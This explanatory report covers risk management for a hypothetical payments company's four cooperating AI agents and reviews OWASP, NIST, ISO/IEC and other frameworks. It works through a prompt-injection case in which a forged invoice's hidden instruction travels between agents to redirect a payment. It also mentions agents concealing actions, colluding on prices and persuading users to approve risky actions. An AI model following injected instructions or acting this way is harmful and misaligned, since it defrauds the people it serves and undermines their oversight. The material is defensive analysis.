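OWASP pairs its list with a principle it calls least agency. Aikido, another vendor, summarises it as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency would limit which records the coordinating agent can open, as least privilege would, and also how many steps the agent may take before it has to ask someone.

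### Lists that include failures without an attacker

The six agencies sort risks into five classes by where they originate in an organisation's arrangements: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. This covers many failures that a list of attacks leaves out.

Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than their tasks require. Design and configuration risks come from decisions made before an agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent uses another company's scheduling component, whose access nobody has properly reviewed. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

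Behaviour risks include agents exploiting loopholes in their goals, misunderstanding ambiguous instructions or concealing what they have done. The agencies also put prompt injection in this class, which makes it the least coherent of the five. If a company made one person responsible for behaviour risks, that person would have to deal with both misunderstandings and fraud.

The agencies pay more attention than OWASP does to structural and accountability risks, which matter most for systems of agents. The agencies also note that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language models, may miss some attacks unique to agents. They still recommend using OWASP's work to model threats, presumably because even an incomplete list is useful.

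Microsoft's AI red team, the group that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. In one of the new security failures, an attacker adds a malicious agent to a system. In another, several agents together produce an output that each would have refused to produce alone. The safety failures include the loss of knowledge in an organisation that hands too much work to agents. Finance staff who stop reading invoices, for example, may no longer recognise a suspicious one after a year or two.

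Microsoft's arrangement suits a company that already has an AI risk register, which can add the new failures and check whether its existing entries are still valid. The agencies' classes are more useful to a company starting from nothing, because most of them correspond to a decision someone has to make. NIST's draft has neither advantage, but it should provide the most precise names for attacks.

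### Risks that arise between agents

A simple way to identify this group is to imagine one agent with all the permissions of the four. If a risk remains, the number of agents did not create it. The fraudster's hidden instruction would still work on the single agent, but there would be no messages between agents to forge.

The agencies describe how errors can spread through a system in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. In their example, a small flaw in how the agents hand over work, not caused by any attacker, makes them plan the same job again and again until the extra messages strain the system. Some agents then fail and invent results, which other agents accept as true. Eventually one agent picks a malicious tool, which benefits an attacker by sending harmful instructions back into the system.

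At the payments company, the invoice agent might misread a blurred total of $1,800 as $4,800 and send the coordinating agent only that figure. A clerk who had the invoice would hesitate over the blurred digit, but nothing the coordinating agent receives shows that the digit was unclear.

**Misplaced trust.** If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who controls the second can influence the first. In the agencies' procurement example, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, although nobody decided that they should. Agents can also trust the wrong tool, because attackers publish tools with names similar to legitimate ones. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

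*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of agents go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or the people they serve. In collusion, agents cooperate when their owners or the public need them not to.

The company's four agents have one owner and one purpose, so miscoordination is more likely than conflict or collusion. For example, if a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the invoice agent and the payment agent might each rely on the other to reject the duplicate. Conflict becomes possible when a supplier's agent disputes a bill with the company's agent. Collusion would be a serious concern if competing suppliers let agents set their prices, because the agents could settle on high prices without any person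 agreeing to it.

Agents inside the company can produce much the same effect as collusion without cooperating. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the approving agents all run on the same model, their unanimous approval may provide little more assurance than one agent's.

**Unclear responsibility.** In the agencies' example, several agents collaborate to approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent made a limited decision, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. At NIST's incident workshop in May 2026, participants discussed the need to trace actions across agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that AI systems may behave differently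 under similar conditions, so investigators can't always reproduce an incident to find its cause.

### How harmless permissions combine

A stranger can redirect the company's money if its agents can, between them, read text from outside, change a supplier's bank details and make a payment. A reviewer would never give all three abilities to one agent, but the company divided them among three agents, so a reviewer who looks at each agent separately finds nothing wrong.

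The forged invoice connects them in five steps:

| Step | What happens | Why the permission looks harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice agent reads the fraudster's email | It cannot change bank details or pay anyone |
| 2 | It reports the hidden instruction to the coordinating agent | It is only allowed to send a report |
| 3 | The coordinating agent tells the supplier-records agent to change the account number | It cannot edit the record itself |
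| 4 | The supplier-records agent makes the change | It cannot make payments |
| 5 | The payment agent reads the new number and sends $4,900 | It pays a known supplier and stays under its limit |

The fraud would also have worked against one agent with all three abilities, but dividing the work hid the weakness from the review that should have found it.

In a better review, the reviewer traces the fraudster's text through the system, drawing an arrow wherever one agent can influence another and looking for a route from outside text to a payment. The diagram has to include shared files as well as messages, because no agent sends a message between steps 4 and 5, the last link in the route. Instead, the payment agent reads the altered account number from the supplier file.

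Following routes also keeps the work manageable as the system grows. A reviewer who compared the permissions of every group of two or more agents would have 11 groups to check with four agents and 1,048,555 with twenty. But twenty agents have at most 380 direct connections from one agent to another, and in most companies shared files add no more than a few dozen.

The agencies recommend a more formal version of this review. They consider analysing each component separately insufficient, and suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An analyst starts from a loss the company wants to avoid, maps who or what controls each action, and looks for circumstances that make an ordinary action dangerous. For example, changing a supplier's account number is an ordinary action that becomes dangerous when the request comes from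 the same email as the invoice.

The company can block the route at any step, and step 2 may be the easiest. The invoice agent is designed to report a supplier, an amount and a due date. If ordinary software accepts only those three items and checks that the supplier's name is already on file, the hidden instruction cannot get through. The fraudster could still lie about the amount. Requests to change bank details would need a separate process, starting with a member of staff phoning the supplier.

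### How small errors compound

Long tasks make small error rates expensive even when nobody attacks the system. Suppose that handling an invoice takes 20 steps, that an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and that any mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the company multiplies the probabilities:

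0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (20 times) = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

About 82% of invoices go through without a mistake. To raise that to 99%, the agents would need to perform each step correctly about 99.95% of the time, or make one mistake in roughly 2,000 steps.

| Steps | Invoices without a mistake, at 99% per step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% |

Real errors are not independent, because the steps share a model and a document. A badly scanned invoice makes every step that involves reading it harder. Suppose 5% of invoices are bad scans, and the agents get each step right 90% of the time on those and slightly more than 99% of the time on the rest, so the overall average is still 99%. The company then gets 86% of its invoices right, instead of the 82% it would get if errors were independent. It gets 90% of the clean invoices right but only 12% of the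 bad scans.

In this example, clustered errors slightly improve the overall success rate. With the same average success rate per step, the overall rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed. Because the errors cluster in bad scans, the company should send those scans to a person, a step it could not identify from the 82% figure alone.

Clustering does much more damage when one agent checks another. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of invoices and an independent checker misses 1% of those mistakes, one invoice in 10,000 slips through. If the checker runs on the same model and misses half of them, one in 200 does, which is fifty times as many. The agencies recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and how well this works depends heavily on how different the agents are. An ordinary software rule, such as one that compares the invoice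 total with the purchase order, is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

The multiplication also leaves out recovery from mistakes. An agent may notice that a total doesn't match and reread the invoice, or the bank may reject an impossible account number. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, as when the coordinating agent builds a plan around an invented due date.

None of these figures covers attacks. A fraudster doesn't choose invoices at random, and a hidden instruction that works on one invoice may work on the next forty. An agent that handles 99.9% of ordinary invoices correctly could still follow the instructions hidden in every forged one.

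### From definitions to a risk register

None of the definitions or lists contains a threshold that the company could copy into its register. NIST doesn't quantify its "range of discretionary actions". The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the scales to each organisation. OWASP, Microsoft and NIST's draft name risks, which helps people talk about the same thing, but the company still has to decide when to switch an agent off.

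Because one dollar limit is unlikely to suit both a bakery and a bank, the agencies could have asked each organisation to state its own, much as NIST leaves blanks in its security controls for organisations to fill in. A company that doesn't have to state a limit can write "low risk" in its register and never decide what that means.

The likelihood column is harder to fill in, and a company that writes "likelihood of prompt injection: 2 out of 5" is guessing. The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. Companies can't yet rely on incident counts either, because participants in NIST's workshop were still asking for consistent terms to classify incidents.

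It can avoid much of the guesswork by setting thresholds for things it can count. The figures below are invented for the payments company, and no standards body has recommended them.

| Risk | What the company counts | When someone must act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text redirects a payment | Routes from outside text to a payment with no check by a person or by fixed rules | More than none |
| Many small losses add up | Total paid in an hour without staff approval | More than $20,000 |
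| Ordinary errors accumulate | Invoices with the wrong amount or payee, in a random sample | More than 1% |
| Nobody can explain a payment | Sampled payments whose instructions staff cannot trace to their origin | More than none |

The first and second entries need no estimate of how often attacks occur. The company can count the routes before the system goes live and again after each change, and can calculate the hourly total from the ledger.

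The third entry takes more work than it seems. If the company samples 50 invoices and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need to check about 300 invoices without finding a mistake, and it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model.

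## Deciding how much autonomy to allow and how people can intervene

The company already made a decision about autonomy when it set the $5,000 limit. The payment agent acts alone below that limit, and a member of staff makes the final decision above it. ISO and IEC have published terms for describing such decisions and a specification on how people can take control of an AI system, but neither document specifies where the company should set the limit.

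### The levels in ISO/IEC 22989

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reproduces six levels from the clause on automation and autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The last column below applies them to the company.

| Level | What the system does | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing alone; the operator fully controls it | A clerk types a payment order |
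| Assistance | Assists an operator | The payment agent prepares an order above $5,000 and staff release it |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions automatically while an external agent stays in control | The invoice agent, if the coordinating agent counts as its controller |
| Conditional automation | Performs a specific task over time, with an external agent ready to take over | The coordinating agent, while finance staff are at their desks |
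| High automation | Performs parts of its mission without external intervention | The payment agent up to $5,000; the supplier-records agent |
| Full automation | Performs its entire mission without external intervention | None, unless the company drops staff approval |

The payment agent appears twice because its level depends on the amount. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that a level describes one driving system inside a vehicle, not the whole vehicle, as is commonly assumed. The company should likewise give a level to each kind of action, because calling the whole payment system "highly automated" would hide the one step that a person still checks.

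The invoice agent is harder to classify. In ISO's vocabulary, an "external agent" can be a person or another piece of software, so the invoice agent is under control as long as the coordinating agent directs it. If only people count, it belongs at high automation, because nobody checks what it extracts from an email. A company that reports levels to its board should say whether it counted control by software.

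ISO/IEC 22989 puts autonomy above all six levels and reserves the term for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. None of the four agents is autonomous by that definition. Most people who write about agents use the word for any ability to act without asking, which is also the sense that matters to the company.

The levels measure how independently an agent acts, not how much harm it could do. A tool that corrects the spelling of suppliers' names could reach full automation with little risk, while the supplier-records agent, one level lower, can redirect the company's money.

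### A scale for software agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise affect its work. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted this scale.

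Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision. They also treat autonomy as a design decision. The company could move its payment agent from level 4 to level 2 without changing the model by having staff edit each day's payment plan and do some of the work themselves.

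A second scale, from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), is easier to turn into software rules. The paper defines five levels for its own framework and does not claim that they apply elsewhere. At A0 an agent only observes, at A1 it proposes actions, at A2 it acts after approval, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

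| Agent | User's role, after Feng and colleagues | Level from A0 to A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Consultant if it asks staff for guidance; approver if it asks only when stuck | A4 |
| Invoice agent | Observer | A1, because it only drafts records |
| Supplier-records agent | Observer | A3 |
| Payment agent | Approver | A3 up to $5,000, A2 above |

Both scales show the risk of the supplier-records agent, which changes bank details without anyone's approval. The company could lower it to A1 on the second scale, so that it only drafts the change, and a member of staff phones the supplier and enters it. The scales differ most on the invoice agent. It ranks at the top of the first scale because no user is involved in its work, but at A1 on the second because it only drafts records. The coordinating agent cannot pay anyone, and staff can still guide it, but it gets the highest level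 on the second scale because it directs the other agents. That seems right, because the forged invoice did its damage through the coordinating agent's instructions.

The highest level of autonomy can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One of the scales it compares describes full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control. Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale requires much less, and a company could already set up such an agent by removing every approval step.

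Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The certificate would lapse when the developer changed the agent's tools or environment. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it passed a chosen success threshold. The procedure has a weakness that matters for payments. An agent that makes many mistakes and never asks for help would pass only once a person stepped in, so it could receive a low autonomy level even though it acts alone. The company should record both what the agent does without asking and how much help it needs to succeed.

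### What makes a system controllable

An autonomy level describes how often people are meant to intervene, but gives little information about whether they can. The controllability project that SC 42 put to a ballot in 2021 became ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). This technical specification defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. To meet its conditions, the system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

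A state is a stage of the system's operation. ISO/IEC recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough for someone to test it or act on it, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. A language model doesn't fit these recommendations well. The specification acknowledges that designers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so there can always be states that nobody has identified. The company can avoid much of the problem by defining states for each payment instead of for the model.

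| State of a payment | What staff can see | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The invoice, supplier and amount | Correct or reject it |
| Awaiting release | The order and the evidence for it | Release or reject it |
| Held in a queue | The time left before it goes to the bank | Cancel it |
| Sent to the bank | The bank's confirmation | Ask the bank to recall it |
| Settled | The ledger entry | Ask the recipient to return the money |

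Each action in the last column needs a control point, ISO/IEC's term for a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. A "cancel" button that removes an order from the queue is a good control point, whereas a chat message asking the agent to stop is a poor one because it works only if the model processes and follows it. ISO/IEC describes a system as out of control if it cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions, and an agent in the middle of a long task may be in that state for several minutes.

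The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe. If a request to approve a payment goes unanswered overnight, the payment should therefore not go through. Some systems approve by default after a delay, which treats the lack of a reply as evidence that the payment is sound.

An AI system can also fail at its job without entering an unsafe state. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the borrower will not repay. The reverse happened with the forged invoice, when all four agents worked as specified but the money went to a fraudster.

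The specification divides the transfer of control between controllers into engagement, when a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement, when a controller releases them. If a clerk pauses the payment agent, pays an urgent invoice by hand and restarts the agent without recording the payment, the agent pays the invoice again. The design therefore has to cover how control returns to the agent as well as how the clerk takes it.

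ISO/IEC wants transfers to happen within reasonable time, but the company has to work out what is reasonable. Suppose the payment system holds every order for one hour, never lets the agent send more than $20,000 in an hour, and staff notice a fraud three hours after it begins. They can cancel the last hour's orders. The most they can lose is:

$20,000 × (3 − 1) = $40,000

Without the hold they could lose $60,000, and a three-hour hold would prevent the entire loss. Every honest supplier would also wait three hours, but most would never notice.

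The specification meets several of the company's criteria for a control. It is final and includes requirements and methods for functional and other testing. But its introduction presents it mainly as guidance, and the company would still need to tell an assessor which states, control points and time limits apply.

### What the human oversight drafts add

TS 8200 applies whether the controller is a person or a machine, such as another AI agent, which wouldn't need a readable screen or rest breaks. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), the committee draft of ISO/IEC 42105, extends the specification to control and monitoring by people. The draft covers all types of organisation and the whole life of an AI system.

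SC 42 began the committee-draft ballot on 20 December 2024. The enquiry draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), followed in November 2025. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on it until 16 February 2026. The enquiry is the latest known stage, so the company should check whether ISO has since published the standard. Once published, it would still be guidance and would probably leave the company to choose its own staffing levels and response times.

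A European draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, may be more useful to an assessor because it contains requirements as well as guidance. Its third part covers human oversight, and it addresses organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. BSI, the British standards body, listed its version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft on 30 July 2026. Neither the European nor the international title mentions agents. General rules on oversight may not account for the fact that supervising four agents exchanging messages is harder than approving one loan decision at a time.

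### What older safety standards demand

Engineers were automating cars and industrial machines long before companies had AI agents, and they had to convince regulators and customers that the machines would not kill people. The standards for these machines call for a defined operating domain, a safe state, a safety case and, for some functions, a limit on the rate of dangerous failures. The published guidance for agents mentions these ideas but rarely requires an organisation to document them.

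The operating domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system may run, for example certain motorways in dry weather. ISO/SAE (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered from 0, whose names closely resemble those in ISO/IEC 22989. At level 4, a car drives itself within a limited domain and, as *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* explains, the user is not expected to respond to a request for help. Limiting the domain makes this possible because the manufacturer can test the car on dry motorways without having to show that it can cope with a snowstorm.

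When a self-driving car leaves the conditions it was designed for or something breaks, it must put itself in the safest state it can, such as stopped at the roadside. IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design, covers the same problem for autonomous machines in general.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around one. The developer states the objectives and argues, with evidence, that the system meets them. An assessor then looks for gaps. This approach suits new technology because the standard doesn't have to prescribe one design.

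Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with safeguards that must work when needed, sets limits on how often they can fail. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, grades them. Even at the lowest grade, a safeguard that acts only on demand must fail in fewer than one in ten of the cases that call for it. At the next grade, the limit is one in a hundred.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (TR 5469, 2024) examines what happens when AI performs or supports such a safeguard. The difficulties it lists include the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. The report also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A vendor creates a similar problem all at once when it updates the model behind a payment agent.

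TR 5469's remedies include a supervision function that uses constraints to keep the system within safe limits. The payment system that rejects orders above $5,000 is a simple version. TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can certify a product to it. SC 42 has been preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with one part intended for requirements. The company should check how far the series has progressed before relying on it. Both TR 5469 and the series concern physical safety and don't usually cover financial losses, such as a company losing money to a forged invoice.

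### Which ideas carry over to agents

The payment agent can have an operating domain, such as dollar invoices that come from suppliers already on file, match a purchase order and are payable to a bank account the company has used before. Ordinary software can check each condition and send any invoice that fails one to a person.

A domain is much harder to define for the coordinating agent. The task "Get the suppliers paid" could involve reading a contract, settling a dispute or asking a colleague about a missing delivery, and the agent chooses among these as it goes. No list of the situations it might encounter would be complete. The company can instead list the actions the agent is allowed to take, but this is a weaker guarantee because a permitted action can still be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw.

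*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) tries to adapt the vehicle ideas to business software. It replaces the operating domain with the conditions in which a policy is valid, and the roadside stop with a rollback to an earlier stable state. At the model's third level, the system handles low- and moderate-risk actions alone and passes on anything outside its domain. The organisation must have enough capacity to handle the cases passed on, which is easy to overlook when the first month brings only five a day.

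Rollback works well for a database but poorly for effects outside it. The company can restore a supplier's old account number in seconds, but not the $4,900 that a fraudster has withdrawn. ISO/IEC similarly warns that some side effects of a state change are irreversible. Stopping an agent isn't always safe either. If the company stops one halfway through a change of bank details, the supplier file may hold the new account number while the invoice record holds the old one. For a payment agent, the best available safe state is probably one in which no new orders go out and every unfinished change is reversed. An agent that defends a computer network may have no safe state, since switching it off could leave the network exposed.

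| Idea | Payment agent | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Workable, if software checks each condition | Only a list of permitted actions |
| Safe state | Hold all unsent orders | Unclear, because tasks may be half finished |
| Safety case | Workable for a narrow claim about payments | Possible, but with large gaps in the evidence |
| Limit on failures | Measurable for ordinary errors | Hard to state, because tasks keep changing |

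Even for the payment agent, a failure limit can cover misread invoices but not successful attacks, because those don't occur at a steady rate. The safety case works best of the four because its writer can acknowledge such a gap and argue that another safeguard covers it.

### Human approval as a control

Organisations often fall back on human approval when they can't define a domain or a safe state. This approach depends on the person reading what they approve.

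Two reasons to doubt human approval as a control are approval fatigue, the decline in care after many similar requests, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" but don't offer an answer or measurements. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often staff approve a bad payment proposed by an agent, so any figure for this control's effectiveness is a guess until the company tests its own reviewers.

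The workload, at least, is easy to calculate. Suppose the agents prepare 400 payments a day and a member of staff spends 30 seconds on each:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes

Approving the payments at thirty seconds each takes three hours and twenty minutes every day. In thirty seconds, a reviewer can compare an amount with an invoice but can't phone a supplier to check a new account number, which would have stopped the fraud.

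Now suppose the company reviews only some of the payments. The numbers below are invented, and the fourth column shows the same 200 minutes divided among fewer payments.

| Staff review | Payments a day | Minutes at 30 seconds each | Time for each in 200 minutes | Includes the forged $4,900 payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 400 | 200 | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Payments above $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 2 minutes | Yes |
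| Payments above $5,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 minutes | No |
| Payments above $5,000, plus the first payment to any new or changed account | 32 | 16 | 6 minutes 15 seconds | Yes |

The company's present rule requires the least review but misses all of the fraud. Adding 12 payments a day to the queue fixes this. Staff could spend ten minutes on each of those 12, including the phone call, and four minutes on each of the 20 large payments, and still finish in 200 minutes.

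The risk of a selective rule is that nobody looks at the payments it leaves out. The share of fraud that review stops is the share the rule selects multiplied by the share of those cases that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 50% of forged payments in 30 seconds and 90% with more time, reviewing every payment for 30 seconds stops 50% of the forgeries. A rule that selects 80% of the forgeries for longer review stops 72%. The selective rule does better as long as it selects more than about 56% of the forgeries (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A fraudster who learns the rule will try to avoid review, for instance by splitting a large invoice, so the threshold should apply to each supplier's total for the week.

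Reviewing only selected payments probably also helps the reviewer stay attentive. If one payment in 2,000 is forged, someone who reviews all 400 a day sees one forgery a week, among 1,999 sound payments. Under the fourth rule, that forgery is one of 160 payments. Forgeries are still rare in the queue, but the reviewer has a stated reason to look hard at each payment.

Reviewers need the right information as much as they need enough time. If an approval screen shows only the coordinating agent's summary, they have to trust the system they are supposed to check. They need to see the original invoice, the purchase order, the old and new account numbers, and the source of the request to change the account.

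The company can test its reviewers by planting forged payments in the queue and blocking them in the payment system so that none can reach the bank. If staff catch all of 29 planted forgeries, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten similar forgeries, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. That would match the limit for the lowest grade in IEC 61508, though the standard doesn't grade people this way. The result may also not apply to a real fraudster who uses a trick that the planted forgeries don't include. If staff miss one, the company needs 46 planted forgeries in total to support the same claim. If they miss several, it should shorten the queue or have ordinary software do repetitive parts of the check, such as comparing account numbers.

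## Choosing a baseline of security controls

Approval queues and payment limits guard against particular ways of losing money. The company also needs more ordinary safeguards around its agents, such as backups, software updates and a rule for closing old accounts. SP 800-53 contains about a thousand controls and enhancements, so NIST offers three preselected sets, called baselines, in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. They are for systems whose failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. The middle one, the moderate baseline, has nearly 300 entries. NIST chose the baselines before companies used AI agents, and it uses overlays to adapt them.

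### How an overlay changes a baseline

In an overlay, as NIST describes it, an organisation can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in their blanks. At the payments company the work could go like this:

1. The company picks a baseline. Losing $196,000 to forged invoices would do it serious harm, so it starts from the moderate one.
2. It adds controls that the baseline lacks. SI-10(5), for example, limits what a system accepts to trusted sources or approved formats. None of NIST's three baselines includes it, but it could stop an invoice's hidden line from travelling between agents.
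3. It fills in the blanks. SI-10(5) leaves the formats open, and the company enters "supplier, amount and due date" for reports from the invoice agent.
4. It changes wording that doesn't fit. AC-5, the control on separation of duties, refers to the duties of individuals, so the company adds "and agents".
5. It adds guidance. CM-4 requires an analysis of each change to a system before the change takes effect, and the company explains that a new version of the model counts as a change.
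6. It records exceptions and the reasons for them. The moderate baseline requires devices to lock after a period of inactivity, but the agents have no screens to lock. If a control applies but can't work as written, the company names a substitute. For example, if nobody can phone suppliers at weekends, payments to changed accounts wait until Monday.

Changing a requirement has more force than adding guidance, which helps people apply a control but creates no obligation. If the company's version of AC-5 separates two duties, an assessor can fail the company for letting one agent perform both.

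### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 that proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. Predictive AI uses past data to forecast or classify, for example when screening job applicants. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the two agent cases in nearly the same words, except that several agents work "in concert" and coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov reported that one of the concept paper's examples of an agent is an office assistant that creates calendar entries. A wrong entry might only make someone miss a meeting, so controls that suit this assistant may be too weak for an agent that pays suppliers.

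In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline with sample entries for predictive AI and a plan for five reports. An overview, IR 8605, is to come first, then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and finally agents. The agent volume, IR 8605D, will cover both single agents and systems of agents. This order lets NIST test its method on simpler systems first, but organisations that need to secure agents, the hardest problem, will wait longest for guidance.

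The project is already late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the overview and the predictive volume to the quarter ending 30 June 2026 and planned to complete the series in 2027, "pending available resources". On 20 October, NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, to change the project's short name from COSAiS to COSIS, but announced no draft there. Web and news searches found none either. If the first volume is at least several months late, the company shouldn't count on a final agent volume in 2027.

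#### Three sample entries

Each entry in the outline gives the control's name, whether the moderate baseline already includes it, the stages of the AI system's life it applies to, and NIST's assumptions. It then lists the proposed changes, with codes for the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline, though it plans to revisit this assumption. A small company that has never used SP 800-53 would therefore have far more work to do than the overlay describes.

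The entry for AC-6, least privilege, extends the control to services, models and data pipelines as well as people. It names AI agents among the "non-human identities" that should have only the access they need. It also suggests that organisations "consider" giving separate identities to the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Because organisations only have to consider this, an assessor could hardly object on this ground if the four payment agents shared an account.

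RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems for weaknesses but leaves the frequency blank. NIST proposes scanning when a system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation defines. Scanning after significant changes would be an improvement for the payments company, whose vendor may replace the model several times a year. The interval is still left blank, and "significant" also needs a definition.

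SI-3(8), which the moderate baseline omits, covers detecting unauthorised commands. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a form or web address. This entry comes closest to covering the forged invoice, but its method wouldn't work well for agents. A filter can look for database commands because they follow a strict grammar, whereas "Our account number has changed, please update your records" is an ordinary English sentence that an honest supplier might write.

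The outline contains eleven sample entries, six of them for controls outside the moderate baseline. All eleven add guidance, but only RA-5 also fills in a blank in the control's text, and none changes the wording of a requirement. An agent volume built the same way would give the company plenty of advice but very little that an assessor could test. NIST asked reviewers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and it named 48 more existing controls as candidates. Several of those 48, including input validation and fail-safe procedures, fit payment agents better than the samples do.

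### The Cyber AI Profile

Overlays specify which controls technical staff should put in place. NIST is also writing a broader profile, IR 8596, for managers who set security budgets. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the draft adds considerations on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

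The draft lists agents among the components to secure, along with models, algorithms, prompts and data. It also covers their use in defense, since some security teams are experimenting with several agents that look for attacks and check one another's work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the complaint that the draft has no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another, as the coordinating agent does. Industry groups also objected, in comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, that the draft doesn't address the demands autonomous agents place on identity management.

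NIST received more than 1,400 comments. It responded by promising stronger material on agents and on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It held a working session on both in May 2026. NIST had planned a full public draft for 2026, but its *Cyber SI Profile*, the page for the renamed project, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

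Dropping the priority rankings from the profile would make it less useful to a small company. The preliminary draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, but in its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that April, NIST preferred to remove them. It argued that hospitals and shops need different rankings, that AI changes too fast for a ranking to last, and that a low priority in the profile could make it harder for a security team to get money for something it considers critical. These are fair reasons, especially the last. But a company with two security staff can't do everything in the first year, and without the priorities it would have to work out the order alone.

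NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever AI adds nothing new. Some commenters thought the phrase hid real differences. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for things such as monitoring data, configuration records and agents' privileges. NIST preferred to say that it had identified no AI-specific considerations, which is clearer but doesn't supply those standards.

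### ETSI EN 304 223

Companies that want finished requirements can use the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI published around the start of 2026. It grew out of a voluntary British code of practice and has 13 principles covering five stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. It assigns duties to parties such as a system's developers and operators, and uses "shall" for requirements, so an assessor can check whether they are met.

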